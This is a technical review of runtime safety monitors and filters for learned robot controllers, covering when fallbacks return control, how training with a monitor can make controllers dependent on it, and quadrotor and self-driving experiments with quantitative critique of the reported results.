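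|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 251 s (0) | 129 s (2) | 152 s (1) | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Suburb | None finished (30) | 108 s (0) | 111 s (0) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Freeway | 565 s (1) | 427 s (1) | 362 s (0) | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Tunnel and city | 146 s (0) | 117 s (0) | 106 s (0) | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Whether control is ever returned makes the largest difference. The autopilot couldn't finish the suburban track even on its own, so the car finished only if the learned controller regained control. Planning reduced the number of returns by 36% to 53%. It shortened travel time on two tracks but lengthened it slightly in the suburb and by 18% downtown.

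Planning had a larger effect on how many runs the car finished when the camera had faults. The table gives the number of unfinished runs out of 120.

| Camera faults | No return | Immediate return | Planned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Temporary | 30 | 21 | 3 |
| Permanent | 31 | 33 | 6 |

Under temporary faults, the planner returned control more often than the immediate rule on all four tracks, yet the car finished more runs with the planner. A low switch count is therefore not a goal in itself. Returning control after a camera clears can be worth an extra switch, but doing so before then may end the run.

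These results measure performance in a system without a safety guarantee. Luo and colleagues didn't verify the autopilot, and its failures in the suburb show that it isn't a reliable fallback. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of the switching penalty, since only the planned return used either.

Unlike Phan and colleagues, Luo and colleagues found that the settings mattered. The number of switches gradually fell as they raised the weight of the switching penalty from 0 to 1. Penalising switches heavily while ignoring speed made the car much slower. More planning also reduced switching, from 6.25 switches per run with 100 simulations per decision to 3.33 with 2,000, but it didn't steadily improve average travel time, which was 197 seconds with 500 simulations and 230 to 235 seconds with 100, 1,000 or 2,000.

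A decision took 0.94 seconds with 500 simulations and 3 seconds with 2,000. This would be far too slow for starting an intervention but is acceptable for ending one, because the fallback drives the car in the meantime. The delay adds to the dwell time, and the situation may change before the planner finishes. If a new event occurs, the system discards the unfinished calculation and starts again.

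The handover also takes time. To save computing power, only one controller runs at a time, so the learned controller must first run in the background until it catches up with the car's current state. Luo and colleagues also block returns at intersections and roundabouts and during lane changes. When they removed these rules, the number of returns hardly changed, but the planned system failed to finish four of its 30 freeway runs, up from none with the rules in place. They suspect that switching at high speed without first slowing down made the car unstable.

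## Training the learned controller with the monitor in place

If a learned controller keeps repeating an error, further training can remove the error, while changing the return condition only affects how often the fallback has to correct it. Engineers usually train these controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation. They have to decide whether the monitor runs during training and what the learning algorithm records when the monitor intervenes. These choices affect how often the monitor intervenes later and how quickly the machine does its task. They can also make the controller dependent on the monitor, so that it can't stay safe or finish its task once the monitor is off.

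### What the learning algorithm records

At each training step, the algorithm stores a sample that contains, roughly, the current state, a command, and the reward and next state that followed. Hamilton and colleagues compare five ways to fill in this sample.

| Training | Command recorded | Outcome recorded | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Proposed | Result of the proposed command | None |
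| No monitor, penalised | Proposed | Result of the proposed command | For breaking a safety rule |
| Monitor, unpenalised | Proposed | Result of the executed command | None |
| Monitor, penalised | Proposed | Result of the executed command | For each step with an intervention |
| Monitor, corrected commands | Executed | Result of the executed command | None |

Suppose a car approaches a wall, the learned controller commands full throttle, and the monitor brakes instead. If the training sample records the controller's command without a penalty, it pairs full throttle with a car that slows down safely. Any other rejected command would have had the same result, so the algorithm can't learn which commands are dangerous. Adding a penalty makes full throttle score worse than braking. If the sample records the monitor's command instead, it pairs braking with slowing down, and nothing in it discourages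 the controller from proposing full throttle again.

When the monitor rejects a command, Phan and colleagues use a simulator to predict the state the machine would have reached one step later. The algorithm records the rejected command with the predicted state and a penalty, so the controller can learn from a dangerous command that the machine never carried out.

### Testing 880 controllers with the monitor on and off

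Hamilton and colleagues trained their 880 controllers in 88 configurations. The tasks were holding a pendulum upright and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. For docking, they tested both switching monitors and filters, each with an explicit and an implicit boundary. They also compared two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is on-policy, so it learns only from recent runs of the current controller. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy, so it also reuses samples from earlier versions of the controller.

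The pendulum task was too easy to show differences between most of the methods. With PPO, every group except the one trained on corrected commands kept the pendulum upright in all tests without intervention. Docking was harder. The table shows the share of successful dockings for PPO and a switching monitor with an implicit boundary. Each figure covers 1,000 test runs of ten controllers.

| Training | 2D, monitor on | 2D, monitor off | 3D, monitor on | 3D, monitor off |
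|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 73% | 27% | 35% | 27% |
| No monitor, penalised | 91% | 93% | 81% | 79% |
| Monitor, unpenalised | 92% | 34% | 50% | 44% |
| Monitor, penalised | 73% | 46% | 89% | 92% |
| Monitor, corrected commands | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

In the two-dimensional docking task, controllers trained with the monitor but without a penalty docked in 92% of runs with the monitor on and 34% with it off. In the three-dimensional task, controllers trained with a penalty did about equally well with the monitor on or off, and the monitor overrode only one command in 1,000 runs.

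If success drops without the monitor, that doesn't prove that training with the monitor caused the drop. Hamilton and colleagues write that only controllers trained with a monitor can become dependent on it, but in two dimensions, success also fell from 73% to 27% for controllers trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty. Neither this group nor the group trained with the monitor was penalized for speeding during training.

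A controller can also depend on the monitor to stay safe but not to complete its task. With an explicit boundary in two dimensions, the unpenalised controllers docked in 85% of runs with the monitor on and 83% with it off. But without the monitor, they broke the speed limit in 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Evaluators should therefore record violations as well as task success when they switch the monitor off.

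The monitor also does not guarantee a successful docking. It enforces a speed limit of 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre of distance from the target. The limit is therefore 0.24 m/s at 20 metres, where the docking zone begins, but any arrival above 0.2 m/s counts as a crash in this task.

#### How much the results vary

The published standard deviations are 0.27 for the 92% success rate and 0.47 for the 34% rate. When each run either succeeds or fails, the success rate p fixes the standard deviation at √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.47 for p = 0.34, whether or not the ten controllers behave alike. Hamilton and colleagues take the larger spread as evidence that only some of the controllers became dependent. That may be true, but the spread isn't evidence for it.

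The number of controllers limits the precision of these results more than the number of test runs does. If each training run produced a controller that either always docked or never did, the standard error of the 34% figure would be about 15 percentage points. The fall from 92% to 34% is large enough to be convincing, but the difference between 50% and 44% in three dimensions could easily be due to chance.

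#### Whether the penalty was large enough

The penalty kept the controller from depending on the monitor in three dimensions but not in two. The size of the penalty may explain the difference. The controller lost 0.001 points for each step with an intervention and at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit, while it earned 1 point for a successful docking.

With the explicit switching monitor in two dimensions, the unpenalised controllers averaged 242 intervention steps per run and a return of −22.5, which is consistent with a loss of about 0.1 points per intervention step. With the implicit monitor, they averaged 137 intervention steps and a return of 2.0, so the interventions lowered the return by only about 0.14 points per run. Training with penalties therefore gave controllers a strong incentive to slow down under the explicit monitor and almost none under the implicit one. The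 penalised controllers had about 1 intervention step per run under the explicit monitor and 108 under the implicit one.

The training settings also favored speed, because a reward received 100 steps later counted for about a third as much. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work. Engineers who use a penalty should check that it outweighs the benefit of any time the controller saves by relying on the monitor.

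An effective penalty can slow the task down. Under the explicit switching monitor, the penalised controllers took about twice as many steps per run as the unpenalised ones. Part of that difference comes from obeying the speed limit, since the penalty covered speeding as well as interventions.

#### Filters and the overall ranking

Filters intervened much more often than switching monitors, even with controllers that rarely broke the limits on their own. In two dimensions, controllers trained with a penalty for violations but no monitor broke the speed limit in about one step per run when flown without a monitor. An explicit filter still changed their commands in 135 steps per run. It reduced performance only slightly, with success at 68% instead of 69% and runs about 3% longer.

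An implicit filter reduced performance far more in three dimensions. Controllers that docked in 80% of runs without the filter docked in only 3% with it, and it intervened at every step. With the filter on, the three groups trained with it had the same average return and run length to four decimal places, so the filter evidently determined the outcome almost regardless of the commands the controllers proposed. An evaluator who saw only the runs with the filter on might have blamed the controllers for the failures.

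Hamilton and colleagues' first choice is to train without a monitor and penalize violations. If the controller has to stay safe while it learns, they recommend training with the monitor and penalizing interventions. Among monitors, they prefer switching with an explicit boundary, because switching interferes late and leaves the controller free to explore. Controllers trained with filters succeeded earlier in training but needed more samples to reach a high return. Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that a well-designed reward generally matters more than preventing violations during training.

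Their conclusion that on-policy algorithms benefit more from the monitor has weaker support. Controllers trained with SAC rarely docked, and even the best group succeeded in only 11% of runs. The reward values were chosen for PPO, which may explain the failure better than the monitor does.

### Training on replaced commands

Training PPO on corrected commands failed in every task. No group docked in more than 3% of runs. On the pendulum, the monitor had to override the controller in 28 of 200 steps on average, and without the monitor the pendulum tipped past the limit after about 65 steps. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the interventions left the controller too little opportunity to explore. Another likely cause is that PPO's calculations assume the current controller chose the recorded commands, which is false when the monitor has replaced one.

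Phan and colleagues found a similar failure with two other algorithms on a pendulum mounted on a cart. They trained each controller for a million steps and tested it from 1,000 starting states. Each test ended at the first unrecoverable command or after 500 steps. Controllers trained on the fallback's replacement commands issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests, after about 15 steps on average, while controllers trained with a penalty issued none. Replacing rejected commands with random recoverable ones instead of the fallback's also led to an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests.

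This test of dependence is strict because a single rejected command counts as a failure, even if the monitor could have kept the pendulum upright with one brief correction. The results therefore don't show how the controllers would have performed under protection. Besides the penalty, the two training methods also differed in what happened after an unrecoverable command. Training on replacements continued, while the penalised version ended the run, so the controller lost up to 10 points for every remaining step. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of recording the rejected command from the effect of ending the run.

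Controllers trained on corrected commands don't always need the monitor afterward. In the study by Hamilton and colleagues, pendulum controllers trained this way with SAC completed every test without it. The outcome evidently depends on the algorithm and the details of the task, so engineers who choose this method should test the finished controller with the monitor off.

### Retraining during interventions

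After the machine enters service, training can continue without weakening the safety guarantee. Phan and colleagues retrain the learned controller whenever the fallback is in control. Meanwhile, the learned controller keeps generating commands that the machine doesn't carry out, and a simulator predicts the result of each.

On the rover, a command that would trigger the fallback scores −20,000 points, and reaching the target scores 10,000. Every other step loses a small amount that grows with the distance to the target. The algorithm adds random noise to the proposed commands before recording them, which gives it more varied samples without disturbing the rover's real motion. Retraining also starts with the million samples left over from initial training, which kept learning stable and let the first update happen immediately.

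The fallback was in control for roughly 71,000 steps across the 10,000 protected runs, and each of those steps produced one update. To measure the benefit, Phan and colleagues tested several versions of the controller on its own from the same 1,000 starting states, ending a run when the monitor would have intervened.

| Version of the controller | Reached the switching condition | Timed out | Reached the target |
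|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| 71,000 more updates of initial training | 108 | 224 | 668 |
| 1 million more | 108 | 78 | 814 |
| 3 million more | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Retraining during interventions achieved more in 71,000 updates than ordinary training did in 3 million. Phan and colleagues say this is because retraining concentrates on states near the switching boundary where the controller has just made an error, whereas ordinary training starts from random places, many of them in open ground. The intervention rate per run was 4.6% over all the protected runs, between the original controller's 10% and the final controller's 0.8%, as expected if the controller improved along the way.

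The increase from 865 to 970 probably overstates the benefit to the protected rover, because the fallback might have rescued some of the runs that the test ended. The totals for the protected runs don't include how many reached the target. The obstacles stayed in the same places, so a rover that moved to a new site might need to retrain. There were no repeats with different random seeds, so the size of the improvement may be partly due to chance.

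The same method corrected a deliberately undertrained controller for an artificial pancreas. Delivered insulin can't be removed, so the fallback stops the pump. The monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the monitor, the original controller issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs and the retrained one in none. Average return rose from 824 to 2,402, mostly because runs lasted the full 500 steps instead of 217. Return per step rose by about 26%. The reported 61 updates are hard to reconcile with 250 runs that each led to retraining, so how quickly the controller improved is uncertain.

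### When filtering costs no return

These experiments leave open whether a monitor limits what a controller can eventually learn. Oh and colleagues settle the question for a perfect filter, which blocks only commands that could take the machine out of the viability kernel. If training reaches the optimum and the filter stays on, the controller earns as much as the best safe policy. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem assumes that

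- every training run starts inside the viability kernel,
- the machine's behaviour and the rewards don't change over time,
- the rewards are bounded, and
- a perfect filter exists, and its output depends only on the current state and the proposed command.

The proof treats the filter as part of the machine's surroundings. Let φ(s, a) be the command that the filter sends when the controller proposes a in state s. Let r be the reward, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The best achievable return V from each state then satisfies

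V(s) = max over all commands a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × expected V(next state) }.

The filter φ passes every safe command unchanged and replaces every unsafe command with a safe one, so the values of φ(s, a) over all commands a are exactly the safe commands. Maximizing over all commands with the filter therefore gives the same result as maximizing over the safe commands alone, which defines the return of the best safe policy. Because the equation has only one bounded solution, the optimal return with the filter equals the return of the best safe policy. A controller that comes within some amount of the optimum during filtered training is therefore within the same amount of the best safe policy.

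The argument also helps explain the performance lost under stricter monitors. If a monitor's output depends only on the state and the proposed command, the best filtered controller is the best one possible with the commands that the monitor can let through or substitute. The loss at the optimum then comes from the options the monitor forbids, and interrupting the controller during training doesn't add to it.

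Many practical monitors don't meet the last assumption. If a monitor has a minimum dwell time or a separate return condition, its output for the same state and proposed command can depend on which controller is already active. Engineers could restore the assumption by adding the active controller and the time since the last switch to the state that the learned controller receives.

The theorem concerns the eventual optimum, so it gives no bound on training time. An algorithm that provably converges without the filter also converges with it, as long as conditions such as sufficient exploration still hold. Oh and colleagues describe the result as covering "sufficiently permissive" filters, but they prove it only for perfect ones and don't bound the loss from a nearly perfect filter.

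#### Experiments in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods. One task was the circling drive inside a square wall. In the other, the car had to reach a goal without hitting the wall or any of four pillars. The controller received at least 40 measurements per step, too many to calculate the viability kernel exactly, so they trained a fallback by reinforcement learning. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether the state was safe. The other simulated the proposed command followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and checked that the car would come to a stop.

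Over five seeds, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations during training. The filter based on the network's estimate allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. On the goal task, both filtered methods reached about the same return as unfiltered SAC. On the circling task, the simulation-based filter achieved the higher return and also made training faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that without the filter, driving fast near the wall leads to many crashes, and that the filter let the car spend more of its training on useful driving.

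The comparison leaves out the fallback's training, which took 2 million steps before the controller's own training began. The controller then trained for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circling task. The violation counts don't include any crashes during the fallback's training. The team also chose the network-based filter's threshold by comparing returns and violations at several values, and such tuning can favour the safe method. The results support the claim that filtering needn't reduce performance, but two tasks with approximate filters can't show how permissive a filter has to be.

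### Why an optimal controller can still be dependent

The theorem assumes that the filter stays on after training, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that controllers can come to depend on the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues also tested their controllers without the monitor, and Phan and colleagues stopped their tests at the first command that the monitor would have rejected.

Suppose a car has reached the last point where it can still brake before a wall. If the controller proposes full throttle, the filter substitutes full braking, so the motion and the return are the same as if the controller had proposed full braking. Both proposals are therefore optimal under the filter, and training without a penalty does not favor braking. A controller that learns to propose full throttle here will crash if the filter is turned off.

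In theory, a penalty for interventions can settle the choice without reducing the best achievable return, because the controller can directly propose any command the filter would substitute. The car then moves in the same way and incurs no penalty. In practice, controllers explore by randomly varying their commands, which triggers interventions near the boundary. A penalised controller may therefore learn to stay further from the boundary and work more slowly. Engineers can avoid some of this by reducing the random variations late in training.

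Depending on the monitor does not necessarily reduce a controller's performance while the monitor stays on. In two-dimensional docking with an explicit filter, unpenalised controllers docked in 96% of runs and took 327 steps on average, compared with 93% and 512 steps for penalised controllers. But with the filter off, success fell to 23% for the unpenalised group and only to 80% for the penalised one. The unpenalised group's low return with the filter on suggests that its spacecraft were often slightly above the speed limit.

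A controller that has learned to rely on its monitor becomes a problem if the monitor fails or if engineers later replace it with one that intervenes differently. The safety case then depends entirely on the monitor and the fallback. Penalizing interventions during training also reduces the wear and discomfort that frequent interventions cause, so it is useful even in a system that will never run without its monitor.

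### Learning when to act

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers that choose both a command and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals save computing power and communication but give the machine more time to drift into danger. The monitor predicts the state at the next update and, if the predicted angle is too large, switches to a conventional feedback controller and the shortest interval. During training, the learned controller loses 100 points for each intervention.

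The table shows the average interval in seconds for a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simplified quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The conventional rule picks the longest interval for which a model predicts the machine will keep settling fast enough. The learned results are averages over three seeds.

| Machine | Conventional rule | Trained with the monitor | Trained without the monitor |
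|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.202 | 0.385 | 0.266 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.212 | 0.308 | 0.167 |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.080 | 0.281 | 0.222 |

Removing the monitor's overrides and the penalty shortened the intervals by 21% to 46%. It also roughly doubled the cart's deviation from its target position and tripled the quadrotor's. The controllers in this comparison appear never to have had the monitor during training, so it measures how much the monitor helps training, not how much a controller trained with the monitor depends on it. Haroon and colleagues removed the overrides and the penalty together, so the comparison doesn't show which helped more.

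They also tried training with an automatically adjusted penalty and no overrides. Intervals were 21% to 52% shorter than with the monitor, and the quadrotor broke the safety condition in up to 35% of steps. Hamilton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a penalty without a monitor worked best. The two studies' results also differed on algorithms. PPO performed badly on this pendulum, with an average interval of about 0.09 seconds, while the off-policy algorithms did well. The best training method seems to depend on the task and the reward, so engineers should compare methods on their own system.

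Longer intervals reduced precision. The pendulum's angle deviated about 23 times as much under the learned controllers as under the conventional rule, the cart's position 25 times as much and the quadrotor's position 16 times as much. The runs still lasted the full 50 seconds. These controllers suit tasks where making fewer updates matters more than staying close to the target.

In another test, Haroon and colleagues fixed the update interval near the full method's learned average, about 0.4 seconds for the pendulum, and trained only the choice of command. The monitor intervened in 80.6% of the pendulum's steps. The pendulum starts to fall with a time constant of about 0.26 seconds, so it can drift too far before the next update. The full method avoids this by updating quickly when the pendulum is unstable and waiting longer when it is nearly upright. An intervention rate this high can therefore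 result from a badly chosen task setting, which more training of the same kind wouldn't fix.

The rate per step also overstates how long the fallback was in control, because each intervention shortened the interval to 0.05 seconds. If every accepted command lasted the full 0.4 seconds, the fallback was in control for about a third of the time.

A low intervention rate can occur even when the fallback is weak. On a more realistic quadrotor with 12 state variables, the learned controller reached an average interval of 0.302 seconds with no interventions. But the fallback would have been unstable at its shortest interval of 0.04 seconds. On the linearised model, its largest error could grow by about 19% with each update. Haroon and colleagues kept this setting to find out whether training alone could keep the quadrotor safe where their proof didn't apply. It did in their tests, which included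 changes in mass and gusts of thrust, but the fallback never had to intervene in those tests.

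## What experiments on quadrotors found

A quadrotor, an aircraft lifted by four rotors, can hover as a simple fallback, but only while its battery lasts. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test quadrotor that can hover for 15 minutes. On long missions, its fallback is to fly back to a charging station instead.

Naveed and colleagues' method builds on gatekeeper (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022), which lets the drone follow its mission path as long as a safe backup path remains available. In the battery version, the backup path has to reach the charging station before the energy runs out, so the drone can keep working until it has little more charge than it needs for the trip. Naveed and colleagues report hardware flights with both versions but no intervention rates.

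The margin also depends on disturbances from wind and airflow near the ground, and on onboard computing power. Small quadrotors can carry only small computers, which limits how far ahead a monitor can simulate.

Much of the hardware evidence comes from controllers that weren't learned. A human pilot flew the racing drone in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022). In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023), a conventional feedback controller followed a scripted path. The main untrusted controller in *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) was a standard autopilot. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017), however, the protected controller learned to fly during the test.

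| Study | Fallback | When the monitor acts | Tests | How often it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singletary and colleagues | Stop, and back away from a nearby boundary | Gradually, as the room left for stopping shrinks | Outdoor flights | Two to four times in each of four flights |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | A planned path into a safe set | When staying safe requires a different command | Five flights of about 20 s per filter | 15% to 60% of steps |
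| Desai and colleagues | A slower, certified flight controller | When the drone could hit something within two monitor periods | Real flights and 104 h of simulation | About once an hour in simulation |
| Fisac and colleagues | The thrust that best avoids floor and ceiling | At the edge of the recoverable region, or when the model looks unreliable | Three indoor experiments | Not reported |

### Stopping a racing drone at a virtual wall

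Singletary and colleagues kept a piloted drone inside an invisible box. In one test, the pilot flew towards a side of the box at 104 km/h, or 28.9 m/s. The drone began to brake 15 metres from the boundary and came no closer than 1.7 metres, although the pilot kept trying to push it across. It therefore stopped in about 13.3 metres, with an average deceleration of

v²/(2d) = 28.9²/(2 × 13.3) ≈ 31 m/s²,

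or about three times gravity. To brake this hard, the drone tilted by almost 90 degrees. The table shows how the stopping distance would change if one condition were different and the average deceleration otherwise stayed the same.

| Condition | Distance to stop |
|---|---|
| As flown | 13.3 m |
| Half the speed | 3.3 m |
| Half the braking | 26.6 m |
| Response 0.24 s slower | 20.2 m |

The half-speed figure is somewhat too low, because the drone needs time to tilt at any speed and air resistance helps less when it flies slowly. The last row uses the delay between a velocity command and a simulated quadrotor's response, which Lee (2026) measured in *Aero-VPA*. The racing drone responds much faster. Singletary and colleagues send turning rates directly to its flight controller, which follows them with a lag of roughly 0.02 seconds, and they include that lag in the monitor's model.

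The monitor simulates the fallback's stop 400 times per second, so even at top speed the drone covers only 7 centimetres between checks. Each check takes about 0.35 milliseconds on a 10-gram microcontroller. The method is this fast because it solves no optimisation problem. It blends the two commands instead:

executed command = λ × pilot's command + (1 − λ) × fallback's command.

The weight λ is close to 1 far from the boundary and falls towards 0 as the simulated stop gets closer to the boundary. λ also depends on speed, because a setting that brakes smoothly at high speed would be too cautious at low speed.

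A very short lookahead would not have worked here, because the stop takes 0.9 seconds at constant deceleration and the drone is still moving at almost 60 km/h after 0.4 seconds. *Policy Library CBF* used a lookahead of 1.5 seconds on another real quadrotor, simulating several fallbacks in parallel in steps of 0.01 seconds. In each of two flights, the drone reached 11 waypoints among 10 or 12 moving obstacles. The obstacles were virtual, and the filter received their positions and velocities directly, so the flights didn't test how well it handles detection errors.

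Blending can also make a drone brake earlier than necessary, which the horizontal test does not show. In another test, with the drone at a height of 70 metres, the pilot stopped sending commands, as if the radio had failed. The drone fell at up to 60 km/h and stopped 1.8 metres above the ground. In the matching simulation, which left out air resistance, the top speed was 70 km/h. An object in free fall reaches that speed after 19 metres, so the filter must have started adding thrust at a height of 50 metres or more. A drone with thrust of twice its weight can brake as hard as it falls, so it could have fallen freely to about 35 metres before braking. The early braking does no harm after a radio failure, but it would limit a pilot who wanted to dive.

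The blend also slows movement along the boundary, because a low λ weakens all of the pilot's commands, including harmless ones. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that an optimisation-based filter would allow faster movement there. They consider this difference unimportant for keeping a drone inside a box but important for avoiding collisions in a race.

### Less chattering but more corrections

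Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied filters that plan a safe path in each cycle. The usual version changes only the next command as little as possible, so it often lets the drone get very close to the limit and then corrects sharply. Their version also considers later corrections. It simulates the commands π(xⱼ) that the untrusted controller would issue over the next M steps and chooses safe commands uⱼ that minimise

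0.85⁰ × |π(x₀) − u₀|² + 0.85¹ × |π(x₁) − u₁|² + … + 0.85ᴹ⁻¹ × |π(x_{M−1}) − u_{M−1}|².

With M = 1, this is the usual filter. A larger M makes the filter act earlier when doing so avoids a larger correction later. The safety constraints remain the same, so the proof that a safe plan always exists still holds.

They tested the filters on a Crazyflie, a small indoor quadrotor. It had to stay within 0.75 metres of the centre and below 0.5 m/s, but its scripted path went out to 1.5 metres on either side. The table shows each filter's averages over five flights. The third column shows how much the commands changed from step to step over the whole flight.

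| Filter | Steps corrected | Variation in commands | Largest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.59 m/s | – |
| M = 1 | 15% | 30.26 m/s | 0.46 m |
| M = 2 | 16% | 23.21 m/s | 0.45 m |
| M = 5 | 35% | 13.69 m/s | 0.42 m |
| M = 10 | 39% | 6.18 m/s | 0.30 m |
| M = 1, with a penalty for changing commands | 60% | 15.86 m/s | 0.44 m |

The filter corrected about two and a half times as many steps with M = 10 as with M = 1, but the drone's oscillation near the limit shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. An evaluator who compared only intervention rates would have preferred the filter that made the drone oscillate most. A filter that penalised all changes in the commands also reduced chattering, but in simulation it altered rapid commands that were safe.

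The scripted path lies outside the permitted range two-thirds of the time, so these rates come from a stress test. The filters kept the drone well short of the position limits, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues attribute this conservatism to the strict speed limit and to large errors in their model. They don't report how the filters affected tracking error.

Looking further ahead takes more computing. On a simulated pole on a cart, setting M = 10 increased the time per decision by about 60%. The method also needs a controller that it can simulate, so it cannot be used with a human pilot. In the same simulation, the team also filtered two controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but the Crazyflie flights used only the conventional one.

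### Time lost on a surveillance mission

Desai and colleagues tested runtime assurance on a drone that patrols a model city. Its autopilot flies quickly between waypoints but sometimes overshoots and hits buildings. The fallback follows the path more slowly and precisely. On a course with four waypoints, the drone took an average of 10 seconds with the autopilot alone, 24 seconds with the fallback alone and 14 seconds with a monitor switching between them. Runtime assurance thus made the course take 40% longer than with the autopilot alone, but kept 10 of the 14 seconds that the autopilot saves over the fallback. They don't state how many runs they averaged or whether these were real flights.

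In a longer test, a simulated drone flew 1,505 kilometres between random points in 104 hours. Fallbacks took over 109 times, or about once every 57 minutes. The untrusted components were in control for more than 96% of the time, so the average intervention lasted at most about 2.3 minutes. Interventions that long are plausible because the system also had a battery monitor, which landed the drone when the charge ran low and returned control only once the battery was above 85%.

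The simulated drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor had switched to the fallback, but the computer didn't run the fallback's program in time. Desai and colleagues expect an operating system with guaranteed timing to prevent these crashes. They count as interventions only the cases where a fallback avoided a potential failure. If this means the crashes are additional to the 109 interventions, the fallback came too late in almost a quarter of the emergencies.

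### Learning to fly close to the floor

Fisac and colleagues let a quadrotor learn to control its height between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 metres apart, while another controller kept it steady sideways. The monitor used a simple model of vertical motion plus an unknown disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, and the team computed the recoverable region for the worst disturbance within that bound.

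The learned controller began with all weights at zero, so it commanded no thrust and the drone fell. At the edge of the recoverable region, the fallback applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor. Several seconds of chattering followed. The drone never crashed during the experiment, but the interruptions slowed learning because the algorithm could learn little about its own commands while the fallback was flying. After about 40 seconds, the learned controller could climb. By 60 seconds, it was roughly following its target height, and the fallback intervened only when the drone descended quickly towards a target 0.1 metres above the floor.

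#### Updating the disturbance bound in flight

A fixed bound on the disturbance makes the margin wider than necessary when the air is calm. Suppose full thrust can slow a falling drone at 5 m/s². If the air might push it down at 1.5 m/s², only 3.5 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, and the distance needed to stop from 2 m/s rises from 0.40 to 0.57 metres. If flight data justify a bound of 0.5 m/s², the distance is 0.44 metres.

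In their second experiment, Fisac and colleagues estimated the disturbance from data gathered during the flight, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function and the uncertainty of the estimate at each point. For every height and speed, the new bound covered the range that should contain the disturbance with 95% probability. Computing a new recoverable region from these bounds took about 2 seconds.

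The first update used only 10 seconds of data and made the region too large. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound. A second check calculates the probability that the true disturbance lies within the bound, given the latest measurements, and hands control to the fallback if that probability falls below a threshold. This happened several times, and the fallback kept the drone away from the floor, so it couldn't follow the low parts of its path. An update based on 20 seconds of data produced a region larger than the original but smaller than the first update's. The drone could then follow its path again, with more freedom than at the start and no further interventions of this kind.

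The threshold is another source of conservatism. If it is close to 95%, small deviations from the model trigger interventions, but if it is much lower, the drone may already be in danger when the fallback takes over. Requiring the bound to hold with more than 95% probability also shrinks the recoverable region, which may disappear.

In a third experiment, with a lighter quadrotor and a fixed bound of 2 m/s², the team switched on a fan near the floor after about 45 seconds. Without the check, the drone hit the ground several times. With it, the fallback kept the drone out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight, so the drone missed the low parts of its path. However, the check's probability applies only to the current state, not to the whole flight.

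These indoor tests also had accurate positions from a motion-capture system. *“Provably Safe” in the Wild* describes 16 outdoor tests of a safe controller on a quadrotor that estimated its position from camera images and did its computing on board. The controller failed to keep the quadrotor safe in four of them. With so few tests, the true failure rate could be from about 7% to 52%, but the result shows how much a safety proof can depend on laboratory conditions.

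#### Flying without the filter

Removing the filter after training reduces computation but removes the protection. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trained a controller with a filter and then flew several real drones without it. A laptop computed the commands for three drones in 0.46 milliseconds. In one tight layout, two drones met in a central opening and touched. The paper attributes the contact to the learned controller because the drones followed their commands to within 2.4 centimetres almost all the time.

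### Fewer crashes but more time-outs in simulated forests

Lee tested a learned controller that flies a simulated quadrotor through forests using a camera that also measures depth. The first version learned by copying recorded flights. On held-out recordings, its commands were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 m/s of the correct ones. It still failed all 60 missions, because it had mostly learned to repeat its previous command. Later versions trained on corrections for states they had reached in their own flights, and the best succeeded in 21% of missions.

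Lee then added a filter that remembers obstacles for 15 seconds, limits movement outside the camera's view, and backs the drone up along its own path if it gets too close to something. The table shows the outcomes of the same 180 missions with and without the filter, converted from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 38 | 94 |
| Crash | 130 | 40 |
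| Time-out | 5 | 42 |
| Other | 7 | 4 |

With the filter, 90 fewer missions crashed but only 56 more succeeded, because many more ran out of time. Success rates rose by 30 to 34 percentage points for all six versions of the controller that Lee tested with the filter, but their average speeds were only 1.16 to 1.36 m/s. The drone needs about 0.74 metres to stop for each m/s of speed, because it starts to respond after 0.24 seconds and then slows with a time constant of 0.5 seconds. At 1.36 m/s, it travels about a metre after a command to stop.

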